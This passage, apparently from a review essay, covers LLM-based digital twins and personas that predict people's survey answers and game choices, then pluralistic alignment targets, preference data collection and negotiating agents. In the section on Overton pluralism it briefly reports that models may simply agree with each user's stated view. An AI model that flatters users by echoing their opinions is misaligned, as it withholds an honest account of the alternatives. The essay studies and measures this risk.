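The agents also exaggerated experimental effects. In an experiment on how having power affects trust, the effect size was 0.36 in people, 2.97 in interview agents and 9.64 in survey agents. If these figures are in standard deviations, agents that vary too little would produce this exaggeration.

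### Digital twins built from long surveys

A digital twin is a model that is given a lot of information about one real person and answers new questions as that person. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides the data for 2,058 such twins. A sample of Americans, chosen to be representative by age, sex and ethnicity, answered 500 questions over several weeks. The questions covered personality, reasoning ability, economic preferences and well-known experiments on biases in judgment. Participants also played both roles in the ultimatum and trust games, and the dictator's role in the dictator game.

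The twins' accuracy on held-back questions was 72%, compared with 82% for people's own repeated answers, giving a normalised score of 0.88. The held-back questions were about product prices and biases in judgment, while the games were part of the information given to the twins, so the score doesn't show how well the twins predict sharing. People played the games only once, so the data contain no retest ceiling for them.

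Peng and colleagues ran a harder test, inviting the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, on topics such as fairness, politics and hiring algorithms. The table shows how well GPT-4.1 predicted their answers when given different amounts of information.

| Information in the prompt | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with answers picked at random instead of by a model | 0.629 | 0.00 |
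| None | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

(The correlation in the second row isn't zero because participants in some studies saw different versions of a question.)

A high normalised score can mean little. With these accuracies, random answers would have a normalised score of 0.77 and full twins 0.92 if people were as consistent in the new studies as in the original ones.

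The correlations are more informative. Giving the model 500 answers instead of 14 demographic facts raised the share of variation explained from about 2% to about 4%, a real but small improvement. The twins still varied less than people did on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

On average, a twin's answers were closer to those of a demographics-only twin (0.13 apart, on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the actual person (0.25 apart). Peng and colleagues interpret this as stereotyping. Part of the gap between twin and person is unavoidable, because people's own repeated answers in the original data were about 0.18 apart.

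Correlations varied widely across outcomes. For one question about feeling a lack of control, using the full data raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56. Correlations were higher than average on topics related to helping others, but lower than average where one answer would make a person look good. A dictator game involves both, so we can't predict from these patterns how well twins would do on it. The twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair and can be trusted.

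Neither GPT-5 nor Gemini 3 Pro did better overall. Setting the temperature to zero raised the correlation to 0.23, probably by removing some noise from the twins' answers. A summary a tenth as long as the full data worked about as well.

Other researchers have looked for better ways to use or score the same data. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) selects the earlier answers that matter for a particular task. This worked for new people and new products, but only when predicting purchases. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports correlations across people and across questions separately, and also measures how the twins' errors depend on people's answers. If the twins gave everyone the same answer, each extra point in a person's answer would lower the error (the twin's answer minus the person's) by one point.

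### Older Europeans and retirement

In *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026) used an existing long survey of people over 50, the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE). For participants in France, Germany and Spain, they gave a model either seven demographic facts or about 175 of the person's answers. The model then predicted answers about planning for the future, financial risk and financial knowledge.

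With demographics alone, the model's answers clustered around the average, and it got too many of the knowledge questions right. The longer histories produced more varied answers and more realistic mistakes, although extreme answers were still too rare.

The researchers also tried to reproduce an American study of retirement saving, using agents built from American survey data. In the original study, the effect of each psychological trait on saving depended on the others. Only the agents with long survey histories reproduced such interactions, and some of those had the wrong size or direction. Long histories therefore improve the distribution of answers and some of the relationships between them, but this evidence is about retirement, not social preferences.

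### Two readings of the same numbers

Optimists point out that agents given personal information do better on most measures than agents given labels. Twins' answers correlated positively with those of the people they simulated on 157 of 164 outcomes. Using interviews also narrowed the accuracy gap between the best- and worst-predicted ideological groups on the General Social Survey from 13.8 to 8.6 percentage points. Most importantly, the agents, unlike a regression, needed no examples of other people answering the same question. Park and colleagues conclude that self-reports are a practical basis for simulating individuals, and a startup based on their work has raised $100 million.

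Sceptics compare these results with methods that need less information about each person. Predictions based on four demographic facts score 0.74 on the General Social Survey, and in the new twin studies, predictions based on 14 demographic facts are about as accurate as those based on 500 answers. A correlation of 0.20 is too low for most decisions about a particular person. The twins' average answers were also off by 0.35 standard deviations, which is about the typical error of a survey of eight people.

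Which reading is right depends partly on what other data are available. None of these agents predicts a person's answer better than their earlier answer to the same question does, but a new question has no earlier answer. If a few hundred other people have answered the new question, the obvious alternative is a regression on their other answers. The main comparisons in both studies leave this out and mostly compare one prompt with another.

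The sceptics have the better case so far on social preferences. The most direct evidence, from the games in the interview study, shows no clear benefit from personal information. The twin data would allow a better test. A researcher could hide everyone's dictator-game choice, give a model and a regression all the other answers, and correlate each set of predictions with the real choices across people.

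### Invented life stories

Real interviews are expensive, so some researchers have a model invent the life story. In *Identity, Cooperation and Framing Effects within Groups of Real and Simulated Humans*, Moon, Kang and colleagues (2026) had base models answer the kind of interview questions that Park and colleagues used. They chose base models because the training that turns a model into an assistant pushes it towards a single helpful character. They then matched the invented people to real participants with similar demographics. Finally, they told the model the year, reminded it of the person's political party and had it play dictator and trust games.

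The test was whether simulated American partisans favour their own side as much as real ones do. In a 2019 trust game, real Republicans sent $1.76 more to fellow Republicans than to Democrats. Mistral-Small's gap was $2.00 when the prompt included life stories and $1.06 when it listed only demographics. In a dictator game, however, the stories made the match slightly worse. Real Democrats favoured their own side by $0.66, while the model's gap was $0.86 with stories and $0.79 with only demographics.

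This method can improve group averages and add variety, but, like labels, it can't capture how a participant differs from others with the same demographics. The model makes up the details in the story, and the real participant is matched to it only on demographics. If the story mentions a childhood in poverty, the participant is no more likely to have been poor than anyone else with the same labels.

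### Values taken from real answers

In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues (2026) built personas from real people's answers to World Values Survey questions on topics such as religion, authority and family. They turned each respondent's answers into short descriptions, then asked models to answer other questions from the survey as that person. Averaging over many personas gives an estimate for a country.

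The ten test countries were Moldova, Taiwan, Japan, Iceland, Sweden, Puerto Rico, Colombia, Ghana, Jordan and the United Kingdom. For most combinations of model and country, the value personas predicted national averages better than demographic personas or the country's name did. Gains were largest in countries that rarely appear in training data, such as Ghana. Once a prompt described someone's values, adding their nationality made little difference.

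The answers still varied too little, so the researchers adjusted them afterwards. If the model gives option k, with value rₖ, a probability of pₖ, the adjusted probability is

qₖ ∝ pₖ^(1/T) · exp(β rₖ)

The first factor works like temperature because a T above 1 makes the probabilities more equal. On its own, this would usually shift the average towards the middle of the scale, so the second factor shifts it back. Suppose a model gives the answers 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of 1%, 38% and 61%, for an average of 2.60. With T = 2, the first factor alone changes these to 7%, 41% and 52%, and the average falls to 2.45. Choosing β to restore the average to 2.60 gives about 3.5%, 33% and 63.5%.

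Abels and colleagues chose T for each question using human answers to the other questions. The adjusted distributions match the human ones much more closely, but the adjustment adds no information about the person, so it can't improve individual predictions. They don't claim that their method predicts individuals, and they don't compare it with a regression. They cite an American study by Miranda and Balbi (2025), which found that prompts containing people's values predicted average answers better than standard machine-learning methods such as random forests.

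### Using past behaviour to predict games

A person's earlier choices should be the most relevant facts for predicting their choices in games. *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics* (Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino, 2025) used a dataset of choices that 1,000 Americans made for real money. The dataset gives each person 21 scores, including altruism, trust, and dislike of having more or less than others. Each simulated player received one person's scores and then played an ultimatum game over 100 coins.

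Without the scores, the models accepted nearly every offer above 20 coins. Adding the scores made them reject low offers more often, as people do. The Wasserstein distance between GPT-4o's behavior and people's fell by 69% for responses to offers and by 18% for the offers it made. Gemini 2.5 Pro shifted from offering almost exactly 40 coins to mostly offering 50, which is fairer but hardly more varied.

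The human ultimatum data came from different people, so the study can't test whether the right individuals rejected low offers. It also lacks an obvious comparison with Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which already predicts the smallest offer a person will accept using α, a parameter close to that person's dislike of having less. A language model is useful here only if it predicts better than the formula.

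A more ambitious study asks which facts about past behaviour remain useful when the rules change. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, had a model read records of people playing games and score each player from 0 to 10 on features such as how sharply they cut their contributions after others gave nothing. A second model then received these profiles and simulated new games with different rules. The researchers compared the results with new participants' behaviour, using the score

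score = 100 × (D_reference − D_model) / (D_reference − D_human)

Each D is a distance from the human outcomes. A score of 0 means the simulation is no better than an uninformed guess, and 100 means it is about as close as another sample of people would be.

| Game | No profile | Best single feature | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | −1.0 | 65.5 | 62.5 |
| Three-player bargaining | 40.5 | 77.5 | 53.1 |
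| Requesting money | 12.2 | 73.5 | 70.8 |

One well-chosen feature did at least as well as all the features together. In the public goods games, that feature was the tendency to contribute less after others behave badly. General personas built from the Twin-2K-500 data scored only 18.6 in those games. Some features that sound relevant, such as how readily a player rewards others, made the simulation worse than it was with no profile.

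Profiles worked much less well when they were used in a different type of game. In the money-request game, two players each ask for an amount, and a player who asks for exactly one unit less than the other gets a bonus. Using the best profile from that game to simulate the public goods game gave a score of −68.0.

Predictions that match the overall distribution well can also be wrong about particular situations. In the money-request games, profiles improved the match when the researchers pooled games with similar rules, but the model did better without profiles when they scored each game separately. The profiles also came from different people than those who played the new games, so these results concern populations, not individuals. Na and colleagues cite Binz and colleagues (2026), who found that adding demographic and questionnaire information hardly improved predictions of individual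 responses across many behavioural experiments.

Most studies compare their agents only with other prompts. An exception is *General Social Agents* (Manning and Horton, 2026), which used human data from a handful of games to build agents, then predicted people's first moves in 1,500 new games. On average, the agents predicted these moves more accurately than either standard game theory or a model in which players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. This is a stronger result than beating demographic personas, though it also concerns how a population plays.

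### Training on human choices

Researchers can also train the model on human data instead of describing people in the prompt. Centaur is a version of Meta's Llama model trained on people's choices in a large collection of psychology experiments. When Peng and colleagues used it to build digital twins, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model, the format of the prompts or the unfamiliar questions might explain this. GPT-4.1 trained on the Twin-2K-500 data did no better than the ordinary version.

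Training on survey answers has had mixed results. According to Garzón and colleagues, it reduced the gap between model and human answer distributions by up to 46% in one study and also worked on new surveys, but Abels and colleagues say such methods generalize less well to new questions.

*PALMs* (Dey, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) found that training on survey data can even make a model worse. It compared an ordinary Llama model with CultureLLM, which other researchers had trained on cultural survey data. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, CultureLLM scored 0.48 for the United States and 0.45 for India, while the ordinary model scored 0.52 and 0.49. The two models may differ in other ways, so the survey data may not be the only cause.

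Their own method trains a separate model for each of five countries (the United States, India, Brazil, France and Italy) on data showing which of two AI responses people preferred. For each choice, another model wrote a plausible explanation based on personality, values and culture. The resulting models matched national answer distributions about 9% better on average than the best alternative. But the explanations are guesses based on demographics and the choice itself, so the models may learn a convincing story about a group rather than its members' real reasons.

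A developer can also train a model to follow a preference that someone has written down. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) calculated the best choices in simple games for two kinds of player. One cares only about its own payoff, and the other also cares about what would happen if everyone acted the same way. GPT-4o models trained on these choices mostly behaved as intended, and the training also affected how they set prices and answered dilemmas about self-driving cars.

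This shows that training can give a model a chosen social preference. The training didn't recover anyone's actual preference, because the researchers picked the formulas. To represent a real person, they would first have to estimate the formula from that person's choices, and the model could be no more accurate than that estimate.

### What each method recovers

| Method | Match to the population | Match to individuals | Comparison with simpler methods |
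|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Right direction for most experimental effects, but sizes exaggerated | Better than labels on attitudes and personality, no clear gain in games | Worse than the person's earlier answer |
| Long surveys, United States | Too little spread | Correlation of 0.20, against 0.15 for labels | Worse than the person's earlier answer |
| Long surveys, Europe | More realistic spread and errors than labels | Tested only on retirement topics | Mainly compared with labels |
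| Invented life stories | Often closer gaps between political parties | Limited to what labels can predict | Compared only with other prompts |
| Value profiles | Better national averages, spread needs adjusting | Not claimed | No regression on the same answers |
| Measured traits | Better, especially for responders | Not testable with the data used | Not compared with Fehr and Schmidt's formula |
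| Profiles from past games | Better for the same type of game | Not tested | Similar agents beat game theory |
| Training on surveys or preferences | Mixed | No gain for twins | Sometimes worse than no training |

### Who took part

The studies that match models to particular people cover few countries. The interview and Twin-2K-500 participants were all American, as were the partisans in the life-story study and the people with measured traits. The SHARE participants lived in France, Germany and Spain. Of the studies here, only those on value profiles and on training models for particular countries include places such as Ghana, Jordan, India or Brazil, and their results concern whole populations.

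Some evidence suggests that information about people's values helps a model estimate the average Ghanaian's answers, but none from these studies shows that it helps the model tell one Ghanaian from another. The American results may not carry over. Peng and colleagues found that even within the United States, twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes. A model may also misread what an answer implies in another culture. Refusing a large gift might be a sign of pride in one place, but among the Au or Gnau of Papua New Guinea it might be a sensible way to avoid a debt.

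Personal information could in principle reduce a model's reliance on national stereotypes, and Park and colleagues suggest that it may help most in cultures far from the American one. But collecting it takes time, and a researcher who has already interviewed a person in Accra for two hours could add a dictator game in a few more minutes. The game would measure that person's social preferences directly, and a few hundred interviews that included it would show whether the model can predict other people's preferences.

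## Choosing a target for pluralistic alignment

Suppose a manager asks an AI assistant how to divide a 1,000-dollar bonus between two workers. Ana produced 60% of their joint output, and Ben is raising two children on one income. Reasonable people would disagree about the answer, but ordinary training pushes a model towards whatever raters prefer on average. Pluralistic alignment instead tries to serve people whose values differ. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, define three targets for it:

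- An Overton-pluralistic model presents all the reasonable answers, meaning those that have some evidence behind them or that many people would accept. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions that the public finds acceptable.
- A steerable model faithfully adopts a viewpoint on request.
- A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a chosen population does.

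The table applies them to the bonus, with invented percentages for the population.

| Target | What the assistant does |
|---|---|
| Overton | Explains the case for 500 dollars each, for 600 to Ana and 400 to Ben, and for giving Ben more because of his children |
| Steerable | Recommends 600 and 400 if the manager says that the company rewards output |
| Distributional | Recommends the equal split in 50% of conversations, the output-based split in 30% and the need-based split in 20%, because people choose them that often |

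Each target suits some uses better than others. Matching a distribution makes sense for piloting a survey, but here it would make Ana's pay depend on a random draw. A list of reasonable answers helps a manager think the question over, but doesn't help a program that has to pay out the money. Steering produces a definite answer, but the manager chooses the viewpoint without any say from the workers.

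### Tests for each target

For the Overton target, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) recommends measuring both coverage and validity. Coverage is the share of people's views that the model includes, and validity is the share of the model's views that people hold. If people hold four views about the bonus and the model lists five, three of which match, coverage is 3/4 and validity is 3/5. If only coverage were measured, a model could score well by listing every view it can invent.

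*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured coverage with 1,208 Americans and eight models, including GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek V3. Each participant wrote their views on three of 60 questions, rated how well each model's response represented them, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group people with similar views. They counted a view as covered if its group gave the response an average rating of at least 4 out of 5. Individual models covered 35% to 41% of the views on average, and all eight together covered 69%.

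A neutral answer isn't necessarily pluralistic, because a single centrist answer can leave out most views. Among the seven models also included in a study of political slant, the more neutral ones tended to cover fewer views (correlation −0.41), but seven models are too few to be sure.

Coverage also depends on what the user has already said. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* found that models cover fewer views once they know the user's own belief. If the manager says they like equal splits, the assistant may stop mentioning the alternatives. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (2026) warns that a model can express many views across a population while simply agreeing with each user. A tester should ask each question with and without the user's opinion.

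The Overton target doesn't require personas, so the weaknesses of persona conditioning matter less for it. A model can explain the case for rewarding output without information about who favours it.

They matter much more for steering. A model that changes its answers on request has not necessarily moved closer to the people it is supposed to represent, so Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring

improvement = distance(default answers, group's answers) − distance(steered answers, group's answers)

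Suppose 60% of older workers favour equal bonuses, and a model recommends them half the time by default. When told to answer as an older worker, it recommends them every time. Its distance from the group, measured as the share of answers that would have to change to match it, rises from 10% to 40%. The model has moved in the right direction, but it now represents older workers less accurately and leaves out the 40% who disagree.

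This is a realistic danger when the prompt names a group. In the virtual Global Preference Survey, for example, models exaggerated gender gaps. Horton and colleagues found that models are much better at following an explicit motive. "Reward output" is therefore a safer instruction than "answer as a typical Peruvian manager would".

The distributional target requires the right level and spread, but not the right answer for each person. A model can match the overall total and still be wrong about groups. In an example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of another, equally large group choose option A. A model that reverses the two groups still gets the overall 50% right. A model can also miss a view entirely while its overall error is small. If people split 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers and the model splits 70%, 30% and 0%, only 10% of its answers are misplaced, but it never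 gives the answer that 10% of people chose.

Labels alone usually produce too little spread for this target. Personas based on real people's values come closer when the spread is adjusted afterwards. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) combines several perspectives within each group to try to avoid the narrow spread without training on survey data.

None of this is enough to serve an individual, because that requires a high individual-level correlation between predicted and actual answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, a model given 500 of a person's earlier answers reached a correlation of only 0.20, so an assistant serving one user should usually ask what that user wants.

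### The Community Alignment study

To train a model towards any of these targets, developers need data on how people's preferences differ. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue that the usual way of collecting this data misses many of the differences.

They first surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday requests, such as asking for travel recommendations or help with writing, and chose the best of four responses to each. Two of the responses expressed opposite values, one was balanced and one was a model's ordinary answer. The main analysis used two dimensions from research on the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular and rational ones, and the other from an emphasis on economic and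 physical security ("survival") to an emphasis on individual autonomy ("self-expression").

In all five countries, people's average choices clustered around the balanced position, but substantial numbers leaned towards each of the four combinations of values. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, nearly all the models' scores fell on the secular and self-expression side. Only 41% of people matched or exceeded the lowest model score on both dimensions.

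This comparison somewhat exaggerates how much more people vary than models. Each person's score on a dimension is based on about seven choices, while a model's score averages about three times as many requests, so more of the variation between people is noise. But noise doesn't explain why all the models lean the same way.

The lean affects training because developers usually draw several responses independently from one model and ask people to choose between them. Suppose a model gives a response with traditional values 4% of the time. The chance that a set of four includes at least one such response is 1 − 0.96⁴, or 15%, which is also the average across the models tested. In the other 85% of sets, a person who prefers traditional values can't express that preference. Drawing from many models doesn't help much if they all lean the same way, and raising the temperature didn't reliably help.

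As a remedy, the researchers have one model write all four responses together and tell it to represent diverse values. They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The method raised the share of sets of four with a traditional response from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented response from 30% to 53%.

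To test whether this improves training, the researchers created three sets of responses to the same requests, one by sampling independently from a single model, one by sampling independently from 21 models, and one with the new method. A judge model picked the response closest to a given value, and they trained models on its choices. Models trained with the new method expressed the value more strongly than the original model about 70% to 90% of the time, compared with about half the time for independent sampling, which is no better than chance. Since a judge model made the choices, the experiment shows that such data can teach a chosen value, but not that the data captures what real people want.

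The Community Alignment dataset, which the team collected with the new method, does contain real people's choices. Its 233,319 comparisons come from 3,603 people in the same five countries, and two thirds are not in English. At least ten people judged the same responses to each of 2,582 requests, so researchers can see how much people disagree. The median person took part in 26 conversations, which is useful for studying individuals. Zhang and colleagues don't recommend training a deployed model to favour any one of these values.

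### Training for a spread of answers

Better data may not be enough, because ordinary training amplifies small differences. Developers typically maximize the predicted rating, called the reward, minus a penalty for moving away from the base model. The best solution makes each answer's probability proportional to

base probability × exp(β × reward)

where a larger β means a weaker penalty. Suppose the base model recommends an equal bonus and an output-based bonus equally often, and a slight majority of raters gives the equal split 0.1 more reward. With β = 30, the odds become e³, or about 20 to 1, so the model recommends the equal split 95% of the time.

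Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, show that training can also make a model harder to steer. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side of six cultural dimensions, such as individualism against collectivism. The models soon chose that side on nearly all new questions. With more training, they increasingly failed to take the other side even when told to. On most of the questions where this happened, they also failed to recognize which answer matched which side. After a little extra training on this recognition task, Llama's success at both recognition and steering rose from near zero to over 90%, while its default stayed largely the same. This suggests that the two failures are linked but doesn't prove that one causes the other. The training was deliberately one-sided, so commercial models probably lose less steerability.

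Dierking and colleagues also propose adding a penalty for departing from a chosen mix of views. In theory, the resulting share of each view is proportional to

(share after ordinary training)^(1 − α) × (target share)^α

where α runs from 0 (ignore the target) to 1 (match it). With a target of 50% for each kind of bonus and α = 0.5, the 95% in the example falls to 82%. In two preliminary tests, the method moved a small model closer to the target mix on one dimension while still training it towards one side of another.

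*Spectrum Tuning* (Sorensen, Newman and colleagues, 2025) trains a base model on many answers from the same person or source, so that it learns to predict a range of answers instead of the single best one. The table compares the resulting model with the base model and the developer's ordinary assistant version. Distance measures how far each model's answers are from the human distribution on international survey questions, with 0 for a perfect match. Accuracy is the share of individual World Values Survey answers that the model predicts correctly from some of the person's other answers.

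| Model | Distance: base | Distance: assistant | Distance: Spectrum Tuning | Accuracy: base | Accuracy: assistant | Accuracy: Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 | 42.1% | 40.4% | 42.6% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 | 41.1% | 40.6% | 44.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 | 41.6% | 39.4% | 41.7% |

Spectrum Tuning came much closer to the human distribution than the assistant versions did, but it predicted individuals only two to four percentage points better. The base models did nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the damage of ordinary training.

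*From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* disputes that ordinary training reduces diversity in a harmful way. It argues that trained models give less varied answers largely because each answer is longer and combines several views. That may be true of open-ended advice, but it can't explain the losses in this table, where the model had to pick one option.

Simpler methods help too. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small Llama model on the distribution of Americans' answers to opinion questions. On new questions, its average distance from people's answers was 0.13, compared with 0.22 before this training. Changing the temperature alone reduced the distance to 0.17, so about half of the gain needed no training. Training can also have side effects; a version trained on answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its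 creative ability.

*Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions* (2025) trains a model on how answers change from one group to another. This method beat earlier ones on five survey datasets and needed up to 69% less real data.

*Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) trains a model for the Overton target by rewarding it for covering more views from a reference list and for not repeating itself. After training, a small Qwen model scored 46.7 on an automatic test of coverage, compared with 27.2 when the researchers simply asked it for several perspectives. But another model wrote most of the reference views, and people only reviewed them. A high score therefore shows that the model covers the list, which may omit views that people hold.

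### Should a model mirror existing preferences?

The main argument for mirroring is that somebody's values will shape the model anyway. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) points out that ordinary training aligns a model with a particular group of annotators. Matching a whole population at least gives weight to people outside that group.

A model that faithfully reproduced people's preferences would also reproduce their spite and prejudice. Many students in Athens and Muscat paid to punish people who had contributed generously, and a model that matched them would sometimes do the same. *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) gives examples from outside the laboratory. About 30% of adults worldwide think that raising a child properly requires physical punishment, and fewer than half of respondents in Iraq and Lebanon say that taking a bribe at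 work is never justifiable.

Supporters of pluralism can reply that they never proposed mirroring every preference. The roadmap by Sorensen and colleagues allows developers to exclude unsafe answers and to refuse to steer a model towards hateful views. The right target also depends on whether the model is predicting behaviour or acting. A researcher simulating a public goods game in Athens needs to include the spiteful players, because leaving them out would give the wrong result, but an assistant dividing a real bonus doesn't need to imitate them.

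Kazeev and Phan would instead hold all models to the same minimum standards. A model should be competent, within limits set by factual accuracy, honesty and respect for the rule of law, and should adapt to local values only once it meets these standards. One objection is that the standards are themselves Western. Kazeev and Phan admit that every defence of a standard comes from some tradition, but reply that their standards can be checked against something other than opinion. For example, we can check a statement against the facts and advice against its outcomes.

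This reply is strong for accuracy but doesn't extend to fairness. Facts can't settle whether Ana's output should count for more than Ben's children, and Kazeev and Phan leave such trade-offs to local values. Their floor would stop an assistant from falsifying Ana's output, but it's less clear that it would stop a manager from favouring workers of the manager's own ethnicity where the law allows it.

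A common standard of fairness would therefore have to go further, for instance by ruling out unequal pay based on ethnicity or sex. The best argument for such a rule is that it protects people whom a local majority would outvote, but critics can ask who has the authority to write it. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests basing standards on the model's role and settling them through fair deliberation among the people affected. A model acting as a mediator, for example, would have to be impartial. Kazeev and Phan object that deliberation among people with harmful values could endorse those values, so even this approach probably needs limits that participants can't overturn.

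### Who counts as the population?

A developer who wants a model to match a population's preferences has to choose which population, and the choice can change the result. Suppose 80% of a company's office staff want bonuses to reward output, but only 20% of its warehouse staff do, and nine in ten employees work in the office. Support is 50% if each group counts equally, and 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20%, or 74%, if each person counts equally. Both figures are correct, since the first measures average support across the two groups and the second measures support among all employees.

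The same problem arises between countries. Counting every person equally would give the Hadza or the Machiguenga almost no influence on a global model, while counting every society equally would give each of their members far more influence than someone in India. Counting only the model's users would often leave out people affected by a decision, such as the workers in the bonus example, whose manager uses the assistant.

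The argument for matching the preferences of a narrow population is that local people understand their situation and bear the consequences, but such a population can shut out the people it treats badly, which is the argument for a broader one. Wu and Bodhwani recommend that researchers at least state whose preferences they are trying to match, so that others can challenge the choice.

### Can simulated people stand in for real ones?

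Consulting thousands of people is slow and expensive, so a developer might ask simulated people what values a model should have. Jo argues that reliable simulations could make polling and policymaking cheaper. Kazeev and Phan add that explicit simulation-based methods can be easier to inspect and challenge than values hidden in annotators' ratings.

The closest evidence comes from Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who used Gemini 2.5 Pro to predict how participants would rate models' responses. The ranking of models based on these predictions correlated at 0.88 with the ranking based on participants' actual ratings. But the researchers had given Gemini each participant's written opinion and some of their ratings of other responses to the same question. The result therefore supports using simulation to collect fewer ratings from each participant, but not to replace participants. The researchers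 present it as a cheaper first check, not a substitute for human judgment.

Simulating people from labels alone would be much riskier, because models exaggerate some group differences and miss others. These errors could also reinforce themselves, because one model's mistakes about a group would influence the next model's values.

Even if the predictions were perfect, another objection would remain, because people take part in decisions partly to have a say and not only to supply information. A simulated warehouse worker can't reject the question, organize with colleagues or hold the developer to account. A forecast of workers' opinions doesn't amount to their consent, just as an accurate election forecast doesn't give the predicted winner the right to govern.

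Defenders of simulation can answer that the realistic alternative is often no consultation, or a few annotators who don't represent any particular group. This is a good argument for using simulated participants early on, to find confusing questions and missing options, but a weaker one for letting them make the final decision, because developers have shown that they can consult real people. Collective Constitutional AI, for example, used public deliberation to collect principles for a model.

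## Using one model in many cultures

A company that uses one model in many countries can't avoid every error, so it needs to know which errors would do the most harm. That depends on the model's role:

- An adviser describes the options and leaves the decision to the user. The costly error is to misstate how local people would see an option, or to leave one out, because the user may never notice.
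- An agent makes or accepts offers for a user. The costly error is a choice the user would not have made. An agent that matches the national average still fails users who differ from it.
- A stand-in answers surveys or plays games in place of a population. Errors about individuals can cancel out, but an error shared by all the simulated people goes straight into the research finding or the policy.

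One product can have two roles. An assistant that recommends how to split Ana and Ben's bonus is an adviser, and it becomes an agent once it can make the payment.

### An agent that accepts any offer

Suppose an agent negotiates for a user who is in dispute with a trader over 100 dollars. The trader offers her 20, and if the agent refuses, neither side gets anything. Her α is 0.5, so she would reject anything below 25. But the agent accepts any positive offer, as GPT-5 mini nearly did in Araujo and Uhlig's tests, so it takes the 20 dollars even though she would have preferred no deal.

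The offers she gets depend on what she would refuse, so an agent that accepts anything can leave her worse off, even though she now has 20 dollars. A selfish trader who knows her limit offers 25. If the trader knows that her agent accepts anything, the offer drops to 1, and the trader keeps 24 dollars that would have gone to her.

The loss can spread when many people use the same agent. Suppose traders can't tell who uses it, and people's own limits follow Fehr and Schmidt's rough distribution. In whole dollars, 30% accept anything, 30% want at least 25, 30% want at least 34 and 10% want at least 45. If a share q of people use the agent, a selfish trader earns on average

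99 × (0.3 + 0.7q) from offering 1 dollar, and 66 × (0.9 + 0.1q) from offering 34.

| Share using the agent | Trader earns by offering 1 | Trader earns by offering 34 | Best offer | Average received per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 29.70 | 59.40 | 34 | 30.60 |
| 25% | 47.03 | 61.05 | 34 | 31.45 |
| 50% | 64.35 | 62.70 | 1 | 0.65 |
| 100% | 99.00 | 66.00 | 1 | 1.00 |

(Offers of 25 and 45 are never the best choice.) While few people use the agent, average income rises a little because the agent accepts offers that a few people would have refused. Once about 47% of people use it, the best offer drops from 34 dollars to 1. People who don't use the agent lose too, since most of them reject 1 dollar and get nothing. If traders could see who uses the agent, they would make the low offers only to its users, but they would do so from the start.

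Real people are less selfish than these traders. Still, an agent that never refuses an offer turns the ultimatum game into a dictator game, in which people give considerably less.

An agent can also be too demanding. If it rejected any offer below 47%, the average limit for Mistral 7B, it would turn down a 40-dollar offer that this user would have accepted.

### What people expect of an agent

Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people would object to an agent that refuses offers on someone's behalf, using 1,153 participants in the United Kingdom and 1,505 in the United States. Participants rated how socially appropriate each choice was, on a scale that the researchers coded from −1 to 1, and earned a bonus if their rating matched the most common one. The ratings therefore measure what people believe others approve of.

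The British participants rated ways of splitting £10 in a dictator game. They rated an equal split most appropriate whether a person chose it or left the choice to a language model. But they rated eight of the eleven splits lower when the model chose them, including every split that favoured the dictator. Ratings fell most for giving £4, by 0.21. They fell by 0.20 even for an equal split, so participants seem to object partly to delegating the decision at all.

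The Americans rated how appropriate it was to reject offers in an ultimatum game. Overall, they found it about as acceptable for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf as for the person to reject it themselves. They rated rejecting a 20% offer 0.09 lower when the model did it, but the difference was not significant after correcting for testing eleven offers. When a model made the offer, they approved of rejecting low offers no more than when a person did, but they approved more of rejecting offers above half, perhaps because such offers are unfair to the person the model represents.

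So people in these two countries seem to accept an agent that enforces a user's limit and to dislike one that gives away too much of the user's money. The study doesn't show what limits people would set for their own agents.

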